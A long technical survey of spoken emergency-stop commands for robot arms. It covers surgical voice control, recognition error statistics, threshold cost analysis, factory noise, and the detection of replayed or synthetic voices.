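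Some surgeons reported hardly any trouble with AESOP. Akira used it in 25 gynaecological operations, found almost no problems with speech recognition and never had to hold the camera by hand. *Robot arm in laparoscopic surgery* (1997) covers 52 operations with a voice-controlled arm and calls the voice response exact. These are overall impressions, and a surgeon who has to say "left" twice may not mention it. *The AESOP robot system in laparoscopic surgery* (Kraft, Jäger and colleagues, 2004) reports less favourable results from a larger randomised trial with two groups of 120 patients. Operations with AESOP 3000 took longer, and a human assistant needed fewer commands and fewer manual camera corrections.

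There is less evidence on false commands. Aiono and colleagues write that AESOP could mistake background noise for a command, but they give no figures, and one of them worked for the company that supplied EndoAssist. The patent describes two defences, the robot's name and a headset microphone close to the surgeon's mouth. Only the microphone would help prevent a false stop, because AESOP obeys the word "stop" without its name.

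The continuous mode had one advantage over a stop reserved for emergencies. A surgeon using it says "stop" repeatedly in an ordinary operation, and each time tests the microphone, the recogniser and the arm. A fault will probably show up when the camera is a few centimetres off target and nobody is in danger. If a factory worker uses a spoken stop only once in five years, a dead microphone could go unnoticed until an accident.

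### Better recognisers and old problems

AESOP's error rates can't be used to predict those of a robot built now. Its recogniser compared speech with a small set of stored words, whereas Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2024) control a surgical robot with Whisper, the general speech recogniser that the cube-building arm also uses. *Speech-mediated manipulation of da Vinci surgical system for continuous surgical flow* (2024) reports that its own recogniser has a word error rate, roughly the share of words it gets wrong, of 3.24% for general English. With a recogniser that needs no voice card, users don't have to record one in a carefully adapted accent, although accents can still cause errors.

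Good results on a few hundred commands are not enough to trust a spoken stop. In *Utility of a voice activated system in minimally invasive surgery*, surgeons gave 586 commands to HERMES, a voice system for adjusting equipment such as lights and cameras, and it interpreted all of them correctly. By a common rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials), the true error rate could still be about 1 in 200. These commands also controlled settings such as lighting, where a surgeon can easily try again.

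*User interfaces for actuated scope maneuvering in surgical systems* (2023), a review of ways to control surgical cameras, still lists background noise and the need to repeat commands among the drawbacks of voice control. It gives 2 seconds as the typical time for a voice-controlled task, which would be slow for an emergency stop.

The rule that stopping should take fewer words than moving is still sound, because it doesn't depend on any particular recogniser. Designers can now extend it by letting more people stop the robot than move it. AESOP was tied to one voice because its recogniser needed that person's recordings. The laparoscope robot in *Communication System Using Natural Language for Robotic Laparoscope Guidance* deliberately acts only on commands from the responsible clinician. That is reasonable for moving the camera, but the robot could accept "stop" from anybody in the room.

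A more accurate recogniser also would not fix faults further along the chain. AESOP's voice, hand and foot controls all passed commands to the arm in the same way, so a fault in the arm's controller could have made all three fail. Something similar happened with Senhance, a surgical robot that Asensus Surgical recalled in 2023. The Robot Report describes how the arm holding the laparoscope kept rotating in one direction after the surgeon had disengaged the controls. Disengaging them should have ended the movement, and the remaining safeguard was a separate emergency stop. The company reported no harm to patients, and according to FDA's *Asensus Surgical Inc Recalls Senhance Surgical System*, it told hospitals not to use the robot until they had new software.

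## Robot arms of 2025 and 2026 that halt on the word stop

Several builders of research robots have added a spoken stop, using either a free downloadable word detector or a speech recogniser rented over the internet. In 2026, Xiao and Cossovich reported that their wheelchair-mounted arm halted on all 20 spoken stops, with a median delay of 210 milliseconds from the end of the word to the arm's last movement. An industrial arm described in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) took 1.41 seconds on average. Both tests were small, and neither team reported how often its arm halted without being told to.

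### Three routes from the word to the arm

Xiao and Cossovich's arm sits beside a wheelchair tray and fetches objects such as a cup. A laptop runs two detectors that use openWakeWord, a free library for spotting spoken words and phrases. One detects "Hey Rudi" and then opens the connection to the language model in the cloud. The other runs all the time to detect "stop" or "pause", and the laptop sends the stop signal straight to the arm's controller.

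The language model handled 55 of 60 test requests correctly, including vague ones and remarks meant for somebody else. That is decent for fetching cups, but the five errors are a good reason to keep the model out of the stop function. Local detection also helps with privacy. The stop detector can listen all day because no sound leaves the laptop until someone says "Hey Rudi".

After a stop, the software rejects new tasks while the interruption is active. Xiao and Cossovich do not say what ends the interruption, so it is unclear whether the arm follows the rule that only a deliberate reset may end an emergency stop.

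The software for the industrial arm, a UR3e made by Universal Robots, sends live sound to AssemblyAI, a commercial transcription service, and repeatedly checks for the text. When the text includes "STOP", a signal bypasses the planning software and halts the arm. The language model that plans the movements therefore can't delay a stop, but a slow internet connection can, and if the connection breaks, the spoken command can't stop the arm. The paper bases its conclusion that such robots can work "without compromising hardware safety protocols" on an average delay over a working connection, which is not enough to prove it.

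One remedy would be to halt the arm whenever the service has not answered for, say, half a second. The arm would then stop during an outage, but it would also stop falsely whenever the connection lagged that long. The service also has to receive everything people say near the robot, because a "stop" could come at any time, and this gives people at home a reason to mute the microphone.

The UR3e also relies on the service to recognize the "OKAY" that restarts it. If the software accepts the word inside a longer sentence, somebody who asks "Are you okay?" after a stop could restart the arm.

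The spoon-feeding robot in *VoicePilot* (Padmanabha, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to handle spoken requests, including requests to stop. The user says "Hey Obi" and then a request, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo writes code to carry it out, which can include a stop function. When the team demonstrated an earlier version in public, the robot took a few seconds to react to a command, and some visitors repeated themselves because they couldn't tell whether it had heard them. The later version plays sounds to confirm that it is listening, but stop requests still go through the model.

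Even so, the 11 older adults who tried the later version gave a median rating of 7 out of 7 for feeling in control. Users' confidence is therefore weak evidence that a spoken stop works, especially if they have never needed it in a hurry. This robot's safety depends more on its light arm, its fixed paths and a spoon that can detach in a collision.

### What 20 halts out of 20 prove

A fairly poor stop detector can still catch 20 commands in a row. One that misses 5% of commands has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of catching all 20. One that erred as often as the wheelchair arm's language model, which got 1 request in 12 wrong, would have an 18% chance.

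Despite its perfect score on 20 commands, the wheelchair arm could be missing as many as one stop in seven, at 95% confidence. With a miss rate of 13.9%, it would still have a 5% chance of recognising all 20, because 0.861^20 is about 0.05. The evidence for the UR3e is weaker because three speakers apparently said "stop" only once each. The service recognised all three, but that rules out only miss rates above 63%.

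| Commands in a row without a miss | Highest miss rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Showing that a detector misses fewer than 1 command in 1,000 takes about 3,000 commands without a miss. If it misses one, the total rises to about 4,700. The detector has to be much better than the 1-in-1,000 limit to have a good chance of passing. One that misses 1 command in 2,000 would get through 3,000 without a miss only 22% of the time.

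Giving 3,000 commands at one every 30 seconds would take only 25 hours. A computer could play recordings to the detector overnight, though that would not test the arm.

The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is harder to achieve. In Xiao and Cossovich's tests, lab members ran trained routines on a fixed tray setup, and they report no test of the stop in noise. If the same few people said "stop" 3,000 times in the same room, they would establish a low miss rate only for themselves in that room. A study with wheelchair users is under ethics review, but it may not reveal much about missed stops because its stated aim is to examine how users phrase requests and respond when the robot asks for clarification.

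### How far the arm travels

Suppose an arm moves at 250 millimetres per second, its user takes 0.4 seconds to say "stop", and the arm takes another 0.21 seconds to halt. The arm would travel about 150 millimetres after the user starts speaking, or slightly less because it slows down before it halts. If the user first needed half a second to notice the danger and react, the arm would travel another 125 millimetres.

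The wheelchair arm is meant to bring a cup to the user's mouth, where it may have less than 150 millimetres in which to stop. To halt within 50 millimetres after the user starts to say "stop", the arm could move no faster than about 80 millimetres per second. A designer could impose that speed limit whenever the arm is near the user's face, which would also help when the detector misses the word.

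At 250 millimetres per second, the UR3e would travel about 350 millimetres during its 1.41-second delay. The researchers do not specify whether they timed the delay from the start or the end of the word. If they timed it from the end, the arm would travel about 450 millimetres from the moment the speaker began the word. If "Hey Obi, stop" takes one second to say and the language model takes another three, the feeding robot's spoon would travel a metre at the same speed, so it would probably reach the person's mouth before the stop took effect.

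These are typical delays, but a safety calculation needs the longest one. Half of the wheelchair arm's halts took at least 210 milliseconds, and Xiao and Cossovich do not give the maximum. Some variation is unavoidable because openWakeWord normally processes sound in 80-millisecond blocks, and a word can end anywhere within a block.

The arm moves much farther if it misses the first command. If the user says "stop", waits half a second to see whether the arm obeys, and says it again, the arm moves for 1.51 seconds and covers almost 380 millimetres.

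### Why most stops would be false

The wheelchair arm uses openWakeWord, so the library's published targets give a rough idea of what errors to expect. Its developer aims for detectors that miss fewer than 5% of commands and raise fewer than 0.5 false alarms per hour. The developer calls these levels subjective and hopes they are low enough not to frustrate the average user. They are sensible for a voice assistant, where the user can repeat a missed command, but they were not meant for an arm moving towards somebody's face.

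A detector for "stop" may not reach these targets. openWakeWord's ready-made models detect phrases such as "hey jarvis" and "what's the weather" but not "stop", so Xiao and Cossovich presumably trained or obtained their own. "Stop" is also a single syllable, which gives a detector less sound to work with than "hey jarvis" does.

The library's false-alarm test is also short, with about 5.5 hours of recorded speech, background music and other noise. Even if a detector raised no false alarms in that time, its true rate could be as high as 0.54 per hour at 95% confidence, which is above the target.

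Suppose a detector raises 0.5 false alarms per hour and a real emergency happens once in 1,000 hours. The arm would make 500 false stops for every real one. Picovoice, which sells a competing detector, compares products at a stricter setting of one false alarm per 10 hours, which would still mean 100 false stops per emergency. False stops would be as rare as real ones only at one per 1,000 hours. To show with 95% confidence that a detector achieves this rate, testers would need about 3,000 hours of sound without a false stop.

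Car designers have also faced the problem of false alarms. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, point out that because collisions are rare, most warnings can be false even when the detector is sensitive and has a low false-alarm rate. Drivers dislike false warnings, which makes the system less effective.

A spoken stop has an advantage here because it halts the arm whether or not anyone believes the alarm. The danger is that a caregiver who has restarted the arm after 500 false stops may also restart it after a real one without first checking where the user's hand is.

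False stops make up a smaller share of all stops if people also say "stop" for ordinary corrections, as AESOP's surgeons did. Someone who says it twice an hour to adjust the arm would make about 2,000 intended stops in 1,000 hours, compared with 500 false ones, so most halts would have an obvious reason.

### Setting the threshold

A missed stop is usually worse than a false one, which favors a low detection threshold, but emergencies are rare, which favors a high one. The following table uses invented error rates and assumes one emergency in 1,000 hours. The last three columns show the total harm over that time, measured in false stops, under three assumptions about how bad a missed stop is.

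| Threshold | Commands missed | False stops per hour | Cost if a miss equals 1,000 false stops | Cost if a miss equals 10,000 | Cost if a miss equals 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20% | 0.02 | 220 | 2,020 | 200,020 |
| Middle | 5% | 0.5 | 550 | 1,000 | 50,500 |
| Low | 1% | 5 | 5,010 | 5,100 | 15,000 |

The high threshold is still best if a missed stop is 1,000 times as bad as a false one. The middle threshold is best at 10,000 times, and the low one at a million. The 1,000 ratio might suit a light arm that can only bruise someone, and the million ratio an arm that can crush a chest.

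The same reasoning gives a rule for each sound the detector picks up. Let *p* be the probability, given the sound, that it was a genuine stop command. Let *F* be the loss from a false stop and *M* the loss from a missed one. The expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *F* if the arm halts and *p* × *M* if it carries on. The arm should therefore halt when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when the odds *p* / (1 − *p*) are greater than *F* / *M*.

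Those odds depend on two things. One is how common genuine commands are to begin with. The other is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the sound would be if someone had given the command than if nobody had. By Bayes' rule, the odds after hearing the sound equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The arm should therefore halt when the likelihood ratio is greater than:

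(cost of a false stop / cost of a missed stop) × (odds against an emergency)

For example, suppose a room produces ten sounds an hour that resemble "stop" but are something else. With one emergency in 1,000 hours, the odds against a genuine command are 10,000 to 1. If a missed stop is 1,000 times as bad as a false one, the threshold is 10,000 / 1,000 = 10, so the arm should halt only if a genuine command is more than ten times as likely to produce the sound as other sources are. If a missed stop is a million times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.01, and the arm should halt even if other sources are 50 times as likely to produce the sound.

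NIST (2024), the US standards institute, uses this formula to evaluate speaker recognition systems. It weights both errors equally and assumes the target speaker is present in 1% or 0.5% of recordings, so the thresholds are 99 and 199. NIST can apply them directly because it requires every system to report the logarithm of a likelihood ratio.

openWakeWord's scores run from 0 to 1 and are not likelihood ratios, so a designer who wants a threshold ratio of 10 cannot enter that number directly. The designer would have to record many genuine commands and many other sounds where the robot will work, then calculate which score corresponds to a ratio of 10. The library's default threshold is 0.5, and its developer encourages users to find a better value by testing. Xiao and Cossovich do not report which value they used.

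The best threshold also depends on what the arm is doing. A missed stop is more dangerous when the arm is next to the user's face than when it is reaching across an empty tray, so the software could lower the threshold as the arm approaches the user. It could also use a low threshold while the arm is parked, because a false alarm then interrupts nothing.

### When people switch the stop off

The formula gives every false stop the same weight, but the hundredth may do more harm than the first because it may prompt somebody to mute the microphone. *The dual aspects of robot safety* (Brandt, 2023), which first appeared on Universal Robots' blog, makes a similar argument about arms that halt when they touch something. It compares an arm that halts at a force of 1 newton with one that halts at 50 newtons. Both are sensitive enough in the example, but a loose cable could set off the first, and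 annoyed workers might then disable the function. Brandt offers no data on how often this happens.

For DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024), Germany's statutory accident insurers surveyed 839 people, most of them workplace safety professionals, about other safeguards on machines. On average, respondents estimated that safeguards were defeated on 27.2% of machines, including 10% where they were permanently defeated. This usually happened where a safeguard slowed a task or made it impossible. About a quarter knew of a resulting accident at a company they worked for or supervised, and half knew of a case where a superior was aware that a safeguard had been defeated.

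These percentages are rough because DGUV recruited people at trade fairs and seminars, in journals and through social media, so those who already cared about the problem may have been more likely to answer. Differences between safeguards in the same survey are probably more reliable. Of the respondents, 45.4% said that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, compared with 14.9% for protective devices such as light barriers, which people generally find less of a hindrance. A spoken stop hinders people only when it halts the arm for no reason, so whether they leave it on will probably depend on its false stops.

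*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020) supports this view. Its review of earlier research lists unreliable safeguards, disrupted production and frequent machine stops among the reasons workers bypass protection. None of this research covers spoken stops or homes, but muting a microphone takes less effort than removing a bolted guard, and a home has no safety officer to notice.

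Muting can easily cancel out the benefit of a sensitive setting. In the illustration, the middle threshold misses 5% of commands and causes 500 false stops in 1,000 hours. If these stops annoy someone enough to leave the microphone off for a quarter of the time the arm is in use, the arm misses every command in that quarter and 5% of the rest, or about 29% overall. The high threshold misses 20% but causes only 20 false stops in the same period, so people are more likely to leave the microphone on.

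openWakeWord offers one way to reduce false alarms, a second filter that accepts only voices it has been trained on. Its developer warns that the system then becomes less likely to respond to new voices, so it has the same drawback for a spoken stop as speaker verification.

It might work better for the arm to slow down when it detects a possible "stop" and halt only when it detects a clear one. Slowing down for two seconds is much less disruptive than a full stop that somebody has to reset, so by the formula the threshold for slowing can be much lower. A user whose first "stop" was too faint to halt the arm would then have more time to say it again.

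## Spoken stops in factory noise

Whether a robot detects a shouted "stop" in a factory depends largely on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is how much louder the speech is than the background noise at the microphone, measured in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the two are equally loud, and at −10 dB the noise has ten times the power of the speech.

Suppose a machine produces 88 dB at a robot's microphone, and a worker's shout measures 90 dB at one metre. If the worker stands one metre from the microphone, the signal-to-noise ratio is 2 dB. In the open, sound falls by about 6 dB each time the distance doubles, so from four metres away the shout arrives at 78 dB and the ratio is −10 dB. An ordinary speaking voice, at roughly 60 dB, would be 28 dB below the noise even at one metre.

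*Human-Guided Co-Manipulation of Carbon Fiber Plies* (2026), about a robot that helps a person handle sheets of carbon fibre, notes that background noise has less effect when the person works close to the robot. A spoken stop on the robot therefore works better for a worker whose hands are full or trapped than for one who is too far away to reach the button.

### Motors, echoes, alarms and other voices

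Marvin Norda, who coordinates work on voice control at the German research institute Fraunhofer IDMT, says in Metrology News' *Digital Factories Are Learning To Listen* that the decisive factor is how loud the noise is relative to the speaker's voice at the microphone, not the type of noise. Tests of *Oído* (2026), a speech recogniser that runs on a five-dollar chip, suggest that the type matters too. At the same speech-to-noise ratio of 5 dB, car noise raised the share of wrong words by less than 0.3 percentage points, kitchen and living-room noise by about 1 to 2, and cafeteria noise, which includes people talking, by 4.7 to 6. A filter can remove a steady hum fairly easily, but other voices are harder to remove because their sound pattern is much like that of the command.

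Strong echoes and distant speakers were also among the hardest conditions for *Oído*. In a hall with hard walls, reflections keep a shout from fading as quickly as the 6 dB rule predicts, but they arrive late and blur the word.

Alarms may interfere with speech recognition less than one would expect. In *Impact of noise and other factors on speech recognition in anaesthesia*, Alapetite (2008) had eight people read about 3,600 short comments in Danish against recorded operating-room sounds. Alarms of 57 to 68 dB lowered recognition only slightly, while loud ventilation and the rip of Velcro at 82 dB lowered it much more. The recogniser is now very old, and a factory siren can be far louder than a hospital monitor.

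A robot's own motors are a problem mainly when they are close to the microphone. The extreme case is a drone, whose rotors are 20 to 60 dB louder at its microphone than a person speaking a few metres away, according to Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Normalise or condition?*. Robot arms are usually much quieter. Turcotte and Grondin (2026), in *Lend me an Ear*, put 16 microphones on an arm and found no sign of motor noise in the recordings, but they checked this with the arm standing still, and an emergency stop is needed when the arm is moving.

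*Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (2026) tested speech recognition with a moving robot. One person spoke from about a metre away, and the recogniser got 6.71% of characters wrong whether the robot stood still or rotated back and forth. The error rate was 7.18% with loud background noise from speakers, and highest, at 7.87%, with a hand-held microphone and no robot, so the differences may be mostly chance.

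### Spoken stops on factory equipment

The arm that assembles the Soma cube puzzle was tested on a stop word and on factory noise, but apparently not on the two together. *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* reports that the system recognised "meomchwo" (stop) every time and responded in 1.2 seconds on average, including the time the arm took to slow down. The paper does not state how many times the word was spoken or how noisy the room was. Its 300 trials were attempts to assemble the puzzle.

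The noise result is for "sijakhae" (start), which the system recognised 94% of the time at 10 to 15 dB. The system scored perfectly on "stop", but that score could come from a handful of trials, so it does not show that the system recognised "stop" any better.

A signal-to-noise ratio of 10 to 15 dB is also high for a factory. Typical manufacturing noise is 65 to 75 dB according to the paper, so the voice would have had to reach the microphone at 75 to 90 dB, which requires someone to speak loudly or very close to it. Accuracy fell from above 95% at distances up to 1.5 metres to 87% at 2 metres, although the extra half metre should weaken the voice by only about 2.5 dB.

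According to the paper, all the arm's emergency stops take effect within 100 milliseconds, but the measured response to the spoken one was 1.2 seconds. Much of this delay probably comes from the software sending sound to the online recogniser in one-second pieces. If the connection fails, a local recogniser takes over, but it gets only 78% of basic commands right.

Kiangala and Wang focused on what happens after a spoken command is recognized. They connected the command to a Siemens plant controller, the industrial computer that switches machines on and off. When an operator says "emergency", a speech program sets a bit in the controller's memory that acts as an interlock. While the bit is set, the outputs for the plant and its robots are off and a start signal has no effect. The emergency stop button has a separate bit, so either the button or the spoken command can stop the plant.

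This is a sensible way to add a spoken stop to a button, but the study provides little evidence about noise because the researchers simulated the controller's inputs and assumed a long-range microphone with noise suppression. The plant would also keep running if the speech program crashed or the microphone died. The emergency signal also sends a mobile robot to the nearest safety exit, assuming that its route does not cross anyone's path. This feature would need care in a real factory, partly because a robot with a person trapped under it should stay where it is.

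Wu and colleagues at Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University built a workstation with a robot that moves along straight axes and uses a depth camera to locate the objects it picks up. Its speech recogniser combines a hidden Markov model, an older statistical method, with a neural network. The abstract reports good accuracy for normal operation and emergency stops, but gives no error rate or noise level.

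Fraunhofer IDMT promotes voice control mainly for its efficiency. According to Fraunhofer's *intuitive machine control using speech recognition*, an operator can hold a workpiece with both hands while telling the robot to grip it. Operators can also control several machines without walking between them. The operator speaks into a wireless headset or a fixed microphone, and directional microphones and noise cancelling remove most of the background noise. In 2023 the institute called the system reliable on noisy factory floors and ready for the market, but its announcement gives no error rates. Norda told Metrology News that the team was still evaluating a study of more than 160,000 spoken commands in different noise environments.

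The announcement does not mention emergency stops either, but *Researchers Develop Voice Control for Machining Equipment* (Price, 2023), a trade article about the system, suggests that an operator could shut down the machine by yelling "help!" Price adds that this would supplement the stop buttons, which must still be within arm's reach of every hazard.

A spoken stop is harder to handle when one headset controls several machines. An engineer interviewed by Metrology News has a customer with 25 machine tools and five operators. A master computer can pass each ordinary command to the right machine, but if it passed a "stop" to the wrong one, the dangerous machine would keep running. Halting all of the operator's machines would be safer, but every false stop would then interrupt about five of them.

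### Error rates as noise rises

Lin and colleagues give the most detailed recent error rates by noise level. They tested a small keyword-spotting network on ten commands, including "stop", that a worker might give to a tree-pruning drone. They mixed recorded words with rotor noise from a drone that was not in the network's training data. The table shows the share of clips that the network misclassified after each of three kinds of training.

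| Signal-to-noise ratio | Trained on quiet speech | Trained with general noise | Trained with another drone's noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 2.0% | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| 20 dB | 14.4% | 8.6% | 4.3% |
| 10 dB | 20.0% | 10.2% | 5.4% |
| 5 dB | 26.8% | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| 0 dB | 38.8% | 17.4% | 10.4% |
| −5 dB | 61.1% | 28.4% | 16.5% |
| −10 dB | 76.7% | 46.7% | 30.1% |
| −15 dB | 84.2% | 70.1% | 57.2% |

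The network with the best result in quiet was by far the worst in noise, so a supplier's accuracy figure from a quiet room is a very poor guide to accuracy in a factory. Even the best of the three networks got almost a third of the clips wrong at −10 dB, the ratio for the worker shouting from four metres. These figures include confusions between commands, and Lin and colleagues do not report "stop" separately. They also mixed the speech and noise by computer, so the speakers were not raising their voices as people do beside a loud machine.

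False alarms are a further problem. The network trained on quiet speech classified every clip of pure rotor noise as a word. The network trained on drone noise did much better, but when the researchers set its threshold to allow one false alarm per hour of rotor noise, it missed about 16% of commands at 0 dB and 48% at −10 dB.

The researchers then played the detector real recordings of a drone flying near other sounds. Every version raised 25 to 50 false alarms per hour during sounds such as knocks, footsteps, alarms and traffic, and responded more than 100 times per hour to nearby speech. Some of that speech contained real command words, and only some of the responses would have been to "stop". Still, a detector that raises few false alarms in motor noise may be unusable near people talking. Training it to reject such sounds roughly halved the number of responses.

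Lin and colleagues conclude that the drone needs a wake word. De Simone, Greco and colleagues chose the same solution for production lines in *Context-aware data augmentation for enhanced speech command recognition in industrial environments* (2025). They describe recognising commands and rejecting irrelevant speech as conflicting aims, and their recogniser starts only after a keyword. That works for "left" or "up", but "stop" should work without one. The drone's software already accepts "stop" at all times, while "on" and "off" enable and disable movement. If "stop" is also exempt from the wake word, most of its false alarms will remain.

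### Headsets, microphone arrays and training on noise

Moving the microphone closer to the mouth is the simplest remedy. Alapetite recorded each speaker with a headset microphone about 2.5 centimetres from the mouth and a hand-held one about 15 centimetres away. The voice would be about 16 dB louder at the headset by the 6 dB rule, though the rule is only approximate so close to the mouth. The recogniser got 83.2% of sentences right with the headset and 73.9% with the hand-held microphone. The two microphones did about equally well in quiet, but the headset's advantage grew as the noise got louder. The headset also helped when other people were talking.

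A sensor that touches the body can make speech recognition less sensitive to noise. *NasoVoce* (2026) combines a microphone with a vibration sensor on the wearer's nose, and recognition from the vibration signal stayed fairly stable as the noise increased.

Only people wearing a working headset can stop the robot by voice, which excludes visitors without one and workers who left theirs on a bench or let the battery run down. A factory could use headsets for its operators and a fixed microphone for everyone else, but the system would still miss more of the stop commands from people relying on the fixed microphone.

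A microphone array needs nothing on the speaker. Sound reaches each microphone at a slightly different moment, and software uses the differences to favor sound from one direction. Turcotte and Grondin compared a fixed square array, a directional "shotgun" microphone, and an array on an arm that moved some of its microphones towards the speaker. They played four speech recordings through a loudspeaker and mixed them with noise from a drill, an engine, compressed air, a vacuum pump, electrical equipment and a mine. Whisper then transcribed the results, with these word error rates:

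| Signal-to-noise ratio | Shotgun microphone | Fixed square array | Array moved towards the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 11.4% | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| 5 dB | 16.2% | 12.5% | 8.1% |
| 0 dB | 25.2% | 19.2% | 10.5% |
| −5 dB | 40.4% | 36.1% | 17.4% |

At −5 dB, the fixed array was only slightly better than the single directional microphone, while moving the microphones closer cut the errors by more than half. However, this method is unsuitable for a spoken stop, because the arm responds to a voice by estimating the speaker's direction, turning, finding the face with a camera and moving its end towards it. Fixed microphones where people work would offer some of the same benefit, but would require more equipment to be installed and tested.

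The array's software also causes delay, because it analyses the whole recording before cleaning it. A spoken stop would need a version that works while the person is still speaking, which might be less accurate. Even with the full recording, the processing made several transcripts worse in a test of the complete system. Saladukha and colleagues found the same risk with smart speakers.

Training a detector on the kind of noise it will encounter requires no extra microphones. In the drone test at 0 dB, this reduced errors from 38.8% to 10.4%, and the network still ran on the drone's own computer. The main work is collecting recordings that match the workplace and repeating the tests when a new machine arrives. *MIVIA Speech Command (FELICE Project)* (2025) offers a starting point for assembly lines. It includes spoken commands, noise from real industrial sites, and examples of workers' ordinary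 speech that the detector should reject.

The detector could also adapt to its surroundings after installation. *Domain-Incremental Continual Learning for Robust and Efficient Keyword Spotting* (2026) reports 93.84% accuracy at −10 dB in one household noise environment after only 25 updates. But these updates change the detector after the manufacturer has tested it.

Software can also track background noise without retraining the network. Lin and colleagues tested several methods that estimate this noise from the two seconds before a possible command. The best ones caught about 8 or 9 percentage points more commands at −10 dB for the same number of false alarms. But just after the rotors changed speed, the estimate was out of date, and accuracy at 0 and −5 dB fell by 9 to 16 points with some of these methods until the estimate was updated. A robot arm that suddenly accelerates could cause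 the same problem just as somebody shouts.

None of these remedies works at every noise level, but a robot can measure the noise and respond when it gets too loud. Suppose tests show that a detector is acceptable only when a shout is at least 5 dB louder than the noise. A 90 dB shout then works from up to four metres away in 73 dB of noise, but only from up to one metre away in 85 dB. When the noise is too loud for a shout to work throughout the robot's working area, the software could slow the arm and switch on a warning light, so that people know to stay near a stop button.

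## Replayed and synthetic voices

Noise can make a robot miss a command, and a loudspeaker can make it obey one that nobody in the room gave. The loudspeaker could play a recording of a real person or synthetic speech, and current voice generators can imitate someone from only a few seconds of their speech.

Researchers have studied how to detect replayed and synthetic voices mainly to protect systems that identify people by voice, such as bank logins. Their standard test is ASVspoof, a series of public challenges that began in 2015 with synthetic and converted voices. According to *ASVspoof 2021* (2022), the 2019 round was the first to include both those voices and replayed recordings, and it used simulated rooms.

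### The ASVspoof 5 evaluation

*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifth round. Earlier rounds used studio recordings of about 100 people, while this one used audiobook readings that volunteers recorded on their own equipment. The final test for detectors contained 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 fakes, from 737 speakers.

The fakes came from 32 methods. Entrants could train and adjust their detectors on 16 of them, and the other 16 appeared only in the final test. The final-test methods ranged from MaryTTS, an old speech synthesiser, to XTTS and YourTTS, newer programs that clone a voice from a short sample. Some used voice conversion, which turns one person's speech into another person's voice. Seven of the 16 used filters meant to mislead the detector or the speaker verification. To make the test hard, the people who contributed the fakes had tuned them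 against stand-in detectors.

Each detector scored every recording, and the organisers ranked the entries by the weighted cost described earlier. They also reported equal error rates. Their two baseline detectors, RawNet2 and AASIST, had rates of 36.0% and 29.1%, although both designs had done well in earlier rounds. The best entry that used only the challenge's own training data reached 8.6%. Entrants who could use outside data did better, mostly by starting from large networks already trained on ordinary speech, and the best of them reached 2.6%.

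Detectors have improved greatly since then. Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, ran their company's detector on the same final test and found an equal error rate of 0.14%. It made 521 mistakes in 680,774 recordings. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in a second *ASVspoof 5* paper, report that the misleading filters lowered the challenge entries' performance, but the newer detector caught at least 99.9% of the fakes that used them.

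The organisers also scored each entry at a threshold fixed in advance, as a robot maker would have to set it. A fixed threshold works only if the detector's scores are likelihood ratios. The entry with the 2.6% error rate gave every recording a score above the threshold, so it would have let every fake through. Calibrating the scores would correct this, and a designer would have to do the same with openWakeWord's scores.

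For a robot, it matters more that no fake in ASVspoof 5 was played aloud in a room. The challenge's two scenarios are fakes posted on social media and fakes fed into a telephone line. The baseline detectors also analyse four seconds of sound at a time, about ten times the length of the word "stop".

*Audio Deepfake Detection at the First Greeting* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on much shorter clips, with compression and dropouts like those of a phone call. The best detector's equal error rate rose from 0.36% on two-second clips to 3.44% on half-second clips, and AASIST's rose from 0.99% to 5.88%. *Investigation of Zero-shot Text-to-Speech Models for Enhancing Short-Utterance Speaker Verification* (2025) found that speaker verification errors also increase significantly as speech gets shorter, so both kinds of check are least reliable on a single shouted word.

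### Why new voice generators get through

Synthetic speech can sound natural and still contain faint traces of the program that made it. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) reports that current detectors work mainly by finding these traces. A detector learns the traces in the fakes it was trained on, and a new generator may leave different ones. King also cites experiments in which almost trivial changes to a generator made some detectors fail, even though their training data included that generator.

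Detectors can also learn to rely on irrelevant differences between genuine and fake recordings. In earlier ASVspoof data, genuine recordings tended to have longer silences at the beginning and end, so a detector could score well just by measuring silence. The organisers cut these silences from the ASVspoof 5 test.

The error rate for a whole test therefore depends heavily on which generators are in it. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports an overall equal error rate of 3.60% on ASVspoof 5, with rates for individual methods ranging from 0.48% to 7.74%. The highest rate was for the ready-made version of YourTTS. YourTTS also produced 146 of the 302 fakes that Selvarajan and colleagues' detector missed.

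Detectors can perform far worse outside the benchmark. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which detectors were 99% accurate on ASVspoof but had equal error rates above 50% on other recordings, which is no better than guessing. In *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?* (2026), Ge, Wang and Yamagishi found that detectors caught fake background sounds more often than fake speech, largely because the type of speech was unfamiliar.

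As one remedy, King discusses teaching a detector mainly what genuine speech sounds like, so that it flags anything unusual. This might catch speech from new generators, but it could also flag a frightened shout, which is unusual too.

### Sound played through a loudspeaker

A fake that reaches a robot's microphone has usually been played through a loudspeaker across a room. *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (Müller, Kawa and colleagues, 2025) measures how this affects detection, using human and synthetic recordings in six languages played through 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. Replay raised the best detector's equal error rate from 4.7% to 18.2%. The detector still accepted about 98% of the human recordings, so almost all the added errors were missed fakes. For one speech generator, it caught every fake before replay and 59% afterwards.

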